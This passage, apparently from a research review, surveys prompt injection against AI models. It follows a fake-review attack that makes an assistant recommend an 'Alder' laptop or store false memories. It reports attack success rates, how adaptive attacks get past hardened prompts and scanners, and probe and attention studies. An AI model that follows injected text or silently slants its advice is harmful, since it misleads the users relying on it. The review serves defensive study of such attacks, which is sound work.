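| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 59.5% | 20 points | 8 points |

Under the strongest attack, the gap between answer goals and action goals shrank for the three models already vulnerable to the fake review and grew for the other three. A gap measured in percentage points can be misleading here, because it has to be small when attacks nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. Odds, which are successes divided by failures, avoid some of this problem. Kimi's odds of saving an answer goal were 2.3 times its odds of saving an action goal under the fake review and 4.5 times under the strongest attack. The ratio also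 rose for Gemini and DeepSeek. By this measure, the stronger attack didn't narrow the difference between the two kinds of goal, though its developers had refined it using only answer goals.

Wu and Lim's adaptive attack gives clearer evidence against this explanation. After 24 rewrites per case, the share of cases in which the attack reliably worked rose from 1.8% to 3.5%. Their counts imply that it went from reliably working in 9 of the 17 cases with the emergency-services goal to 14, and from none of the 493 cases with other goals to 4. A large difference between goals therefore remained. Jev's short list of permitted actions may limit what rewording can achieve, so results could differ for text-generating models.

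### What happens inside the model

Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes on models' internal states to distinguish injected documents from clean ones. Across six models, the best probes had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.93 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen injected document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

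They also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes as a model processes later ones. In every vulnerable model, the injected text received more attention when the attack succeeded than when it failed. On their scale, attention averaged 0.8 in successful attacks and 0.5 in failed ones for Gemma-4-26B, and 1.4 and 0.8 for Qwen-3.6-35B. But the injected text also received some attention in GPT-OSS-20B, even though no attack on that model succeeded in a small test.

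The probes don't explain why a model obeys, because they detect failed attacks too. To find out whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its response changes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* with Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. A probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The researchers then took runs in which the model obeyed and replaced its internal state at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted. This had little effect at the first 18 layers, but at later layers it stopped the model from obeying in 80% to 90% of cases.

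*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in Qwen-2.5-7B. A probe could detect whether the user wanted the model to carry out a sentence or treat it as data, even when the sentence and its formatting were the same. But editing that signal at layers 8 to 16 never changed which of two tools the model chose, while editing it at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

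Both experiments used small models and simple tasks. When Wen and colleagues tested their method on 600 indirect injections, replacing the state with the average from resistant runs worked no better than replacing it with random values (43% in both cases). Their method also had weaker effects in reasoning models and agents. The results support separating recognition from obedience, but they don't show which part of a commercial assistant's processing leads it to recommend an Alder.

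### What each explanation predicts

The first three explanations make different predictions about the main kinds of goal:

| Explanation | Brands | Beliefs | Personal facts | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Succeed when the user is choosing a product | Succeed when the question concerns the same issue | Succeed on many topics, as limits on what to advise | Succeed when they resemble a routine step |
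| Visible harm | Few refusals | Few refusals, except for extreme views | More refusals for debt, illness or crime than for hobbies | Most refusals, especially for open theft |
| Apparent authority | Succeed more as the user's taste than as a seller's request | Succeed more as the user's view than as a campaigner's | Succeed often, because users normally supply such facts | Succeed more as the user's own rule |

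The attacker-effort explanation predicts that the differences between kinds of goal will shrink, but not which kind is easiest. None of the four explanations directly predicts that models will use commercial memories more than political ones, as they did in Pulipaka and colleagues' test. Predicting this would require a further assumption, such as that companies train models to stay neutral on politics.

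Personal facts were harder to plant in memory than other answer goals, but models often used them once they were there. Visible harm could explain why they were harder to plant, since many were about sensitive matters, and fit could explain why models used them often. Similarly, visible harm may limit which harmful actions Claude saves to memory, while fit or apparent authority may lead it to act on those already there.

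That account can't separate fit from apparent authority, because a relevant note in a trusted memory file should succeed under either explanation. A tester could separate them by keeping the note's wording the same and recording its source as the user in half the trials and a web page in the other half. The tester would try each version on tasks related to the note and on unrelated tasks. If the source makes no difference but the note's relevance to the task does, fit is the better explanation.

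A goal's fit with the task and its visible harm are also hard to separate, because either could explain why an assistant asked about laptops would recommend an Alder more readily than it would send the student's files to a stranger. To compare their effects, a tester needs a harmless goal that doesn't fit the task, such as praising the Alder in a bread recipe, and a harmful goal that fits, such as sending the student's card details to an unknown address while buying the laptop. If fit matters more, the theft should succeed more often than the praise.

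## Repeating the test with defences in place

Developers can try to stop the Alder instruction before the assistant reads the review, while it reads, or when it tries to act. Only the first two can protect the student's advice, because a defence that checks actions has nothing to block when the assistant just writes a recommendation.

### Defences on what the model reads

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two versions in their false-memory experiment. The simple version told the model to treat instructions in documents as untrusted data and to save nothing from a document unless the user confirmed it. A second model produced the optimised version by repeatedly rewriting the simple one, based on which attacks had succeeded and which legitimate requests the draft had blocked. The final version tells the model to save something only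 when the user asks for it in their own typed message.

A harness can also wrap each outside document in labels that mark it as untrusted and add a reminder after it. The model can still ignore the labels. Another option is a scanner, a separate model that reads each document first. If the scanner finds an injection, the harness can discard the document or cut out the passage.

Model makers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the user when a document contradicts her. Damianakis and Psounis list OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy and a method called SecAlign among the examples. Measuring the effect of this training requires testing the same model with and without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for SecAlign-style training on a small Llama model in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, a November study of combined defences. No attack succeeded against either version,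 but each completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, so the test can't show whether the training helped.

These methods can protect answers as well as actions, but they mostly look for instructions, and a page can mislead a model without containing any. Luo and Chen tested defences against their invented brands. Telling models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources lowered the rate of fake recommendations by about three percentage points on average in six open models, but backfired in the closed ones. Two filters on the finished recommendations removed 68% and 63% of the legitimate ones on average. Placing editorial pages ahead of user posts removed no legitimate recommendations, but only 17% of the fake ones.

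*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports better results with a warning in the system prompt, which recovered up to 21% in accuracy when GPT-4o chose between options presented in a biased way. The two tests used different models and kinds of manipulation, so a developer would need to test a warning to know whether it helps.

### Why a system can block a payment and still give slanted advice

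Some designers assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what can happen next. In one design, the agent settles on a final list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. A stricter system called CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that a policy can, for example, stop private data from going to a stranger.

Suppose the student asks for the best laptop under £700 and wants the answer by email. The agent plans to search, read reviews and email her. An injection with instructions for a bank transfer fails because the plan contains no payment, but one that promotes the Alder can still succeed because the plan allows the agent to email whatever recommendation it reaches. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* acknowledges this limit, using the example of an agent that emails the day's calendar to the user's boss.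 Text in the calendar can't make the agent do anything else, but it can change what the email says.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property "judgment integrity". Let q be the user's request, d the outside material and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be added text that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as an order to favour Alder. The property requires that for every such δ,

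$$J(q,\,d\oplus\delta)=J(q,\,d)$$

Comparing clean and injected runs, as in the Alder test, checks this condition for one δ at a time. The comparison uses rates because a model's answers vary. Of the defences that Qu and colleagues reviewed, CaMeL gets full marks for controlling actions and data flow but none for judgement. Scanners get partial marks for judgement because they may remove the text that causes the slant, but they can't guarantee its removal.

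One of the design patterns limits the effect of a hidden instruction by having a separate, isolated model read each review and return only a number or a yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the results. A hidden instruction can raise the score from its own review, but it can't affect how the assistant reads the others. An attacker could still plant many reviews. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) proposes merging repeated claims about a product so that repetition carries less weight.

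### Defended write rates in the false-memory experiment

The next table gives write rates for the 500 answer goals, on models that save memories with their own tool. The fixed attack is the strongest one from the undefended tests. For the adaptive attack, Pulipaka and colleagues searched for attack text again, this time with access to the defended prompt.

| Model | No defence | Simple hardening, fixed | Optimised hardening, fixed | Optimised hardening, adaptive | Simple hardening and marking, fixed | Simple hardening and marking, adaptive |
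|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

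Simple hardening stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on GPT-5.4. Optimised hardening looked close to a solution until the attack adapted and got most of the goals past it on Kimi. (For DeepSeek's adaptive result, the paper's tables give 25.2% and its text 21.8%.)

The fixed attack also ranks the defences misleadingly. Averaged over the six models, it got 1.3% of goals past optimised hardening and 14.9% past simple hardening combined with marking. The adaptive attack got 17.9% past the first and 14.8% past the second. Published defences often fail against adaptive attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis note that such attacks have also beaten defences built into a model's training.

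Adaptive attacks don't always do better than fixed ones. With simple hardening in place, Claude's write rate was 21.0% under the fixed attack and 6.6% under the adaptive one. A tester should therefore run both and report the higher rate.

Under optimised hardening, the adaptive attack planted answer goals more often than action goals. Kimi saved 64.6% of the answer goals and 37.5% of the action goals, and DeepSeek saved 25.2% and 4.0%. The published write rates for brands, beliefs and personal facts combine defended and undefended runs, so they don't show whether a defence stops one of these kinds of answer goal better than another.

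To check that hardening didn't block legitimate use, the researchers sent 840 direct requests to remember something. The models saved a memory in all but one case, and the saved text matched the request in 95.1% of cases. None of these requests came with a document, so the test doesn't show whether a hardened assistant would save the exam dates from an uploaded timetable when a student asks it to. The test also didn't cover marking, which has no effect without a document.

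The optimised instruction also tells the model not to mention the injection, so the student never learns of the attempt.

### Scanners and false alarms

In the same experiment, the best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, caught at least 99.9% of the injected documents and flagged no clean ones, but the injections came from only 20 templates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on web pages, pairing each attacked page with a copy that lacked only the injection. Both versions kept the ordinary instructions that pages contain, such as button labels and help text.

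On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections but wrongly flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of the injections and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean pages. A small detector trained on the same collection did better than both models, catching about 98% of the injections and wrongly flagging about 1.4% of the clean pages, but it wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages in Markdown, a plainer text format.

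False alarms matter more when injections are rare. If eight pages in a million contain an injection, as in the Common Crawl search, only about one in 18,000 of the pages GPT-6 Astra flagged would contain a real attack. For the small detector, it would be about one in 1,700. The clean pages in this test may be harder to classify than average, but even a much lower false alarm rate would mean discarding many good reviews for each bad one.

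A model's ability to detect injections is also a poor predictor of whether it will resist them. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model recognised the page as an attack when asked separately. A separate scan can therefore help even if the same model does it. Scanning still may not protect answers well, since the small detector did little to stop adaptive attacks with answer-only goals on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

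### Combining defences

Chen, Li and colleagues used 13 components, singly and in combination, to build 65 defences, which they compared with an undefended agent. They tested each set-up on 40 ordinary tasks and 240 fixed attacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. For three of the combinations, they also wrote attacks tailored to the whole set-up and ran each 100 times in total.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks succeeded | Tailored attacks succeeded |
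|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 13.3% | – |
| Text markers | 92.5% | 11.2% | – |
| Limited choice of tools | 52.5% | 4.2% | – |
| Markers and limited tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Action check and text cleaner | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| Markers, action check and two text cleaners | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| CaMeL | 30% | 0% | – |

The four-part combination stopped every fixed attack, but it did no better than the lighter pair against tailored attacks. It also stopped nearly all the ordinary work, although this loss depends on the model. With Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent still completed about half of its tasks under the same four defences.

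Chen, Li and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with one another. In a related case, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. One defence added markers to the title, which made it long enough for the next defence to inspect, and that defence deleted "Help" as a suspected command. In the four-part combination, recording where each cleaned passage came from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still failed.

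All these attacks were meant to trigger actions, so the 0.4% for the lighter pair of defences doesn't indicate how often that pair would prevent a slanted recommendation.

### Checking stored memories

Vendors could ask for confirmation before saving a memory. This works better against false memories than against slanted advice, because the student knows whether she prefers Alder laptops but may not know whether they are good. The request should show the exact text and its source. Such requests should be rare, since *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

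A separate memory manager would have to hold new entries until the user approves them. The choice of manager matters too. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24% of the injected goals and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 64%. Haiku often saved nothing in borderline cases, so a fair comparison would also count the useful memories each manager missed.

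Microsoft says most assistants let users view stored memories. It advises users to delete entries they don't recognise and to consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. Copilot users can turn memory off. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but Paeng's earbud test showed that a model's stated reasons can hide the real influence.

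Deleting a false memory doesn't correct the advice it has already shaped. A visible log would help if it recorded each memory's source, its date, and the later answers that used it. The student could then find the laptop recommendation she should recheck.

### What the retest needs

The retest should use the same goals, questions and placements as the undefended test, and it needs clean runs with the defence on as well as injected ones. Suppose the Alder test gives these invented results:

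| | Names Alder, clean pages | Names Alder, injected pages | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9% | 48% | 39 points |
| Defence on | 4% | 12% | 8 points |

The defence removes most of the injection's effect, but it also cuts the clean rate from 9% to 4%, so more than half of the ordinary Alder mentions disappear. Reporting only the fall from 48% to 12% would leave out this loss.

The tester should then attack the whole defended system, not its parts, and allow the attacker as many attempts as in the undefended test. The scanner should receive pages in the format the assistant reads. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' test, 18% of the attacks that GPT-OSS 20B detected were detected in only one of three text formats.

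The tester needs a separate set of legitimate requests, including some that resemble attacks. A user might ask the assistant to follow a project's README file, save dates from an uploaded timetable, or summarise an article that quotes an injection. The tester should count every request that the undefended assistant completes but the defended one refuses, alters or leaves unfinished. Even if none of 70 requests failed this way, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.
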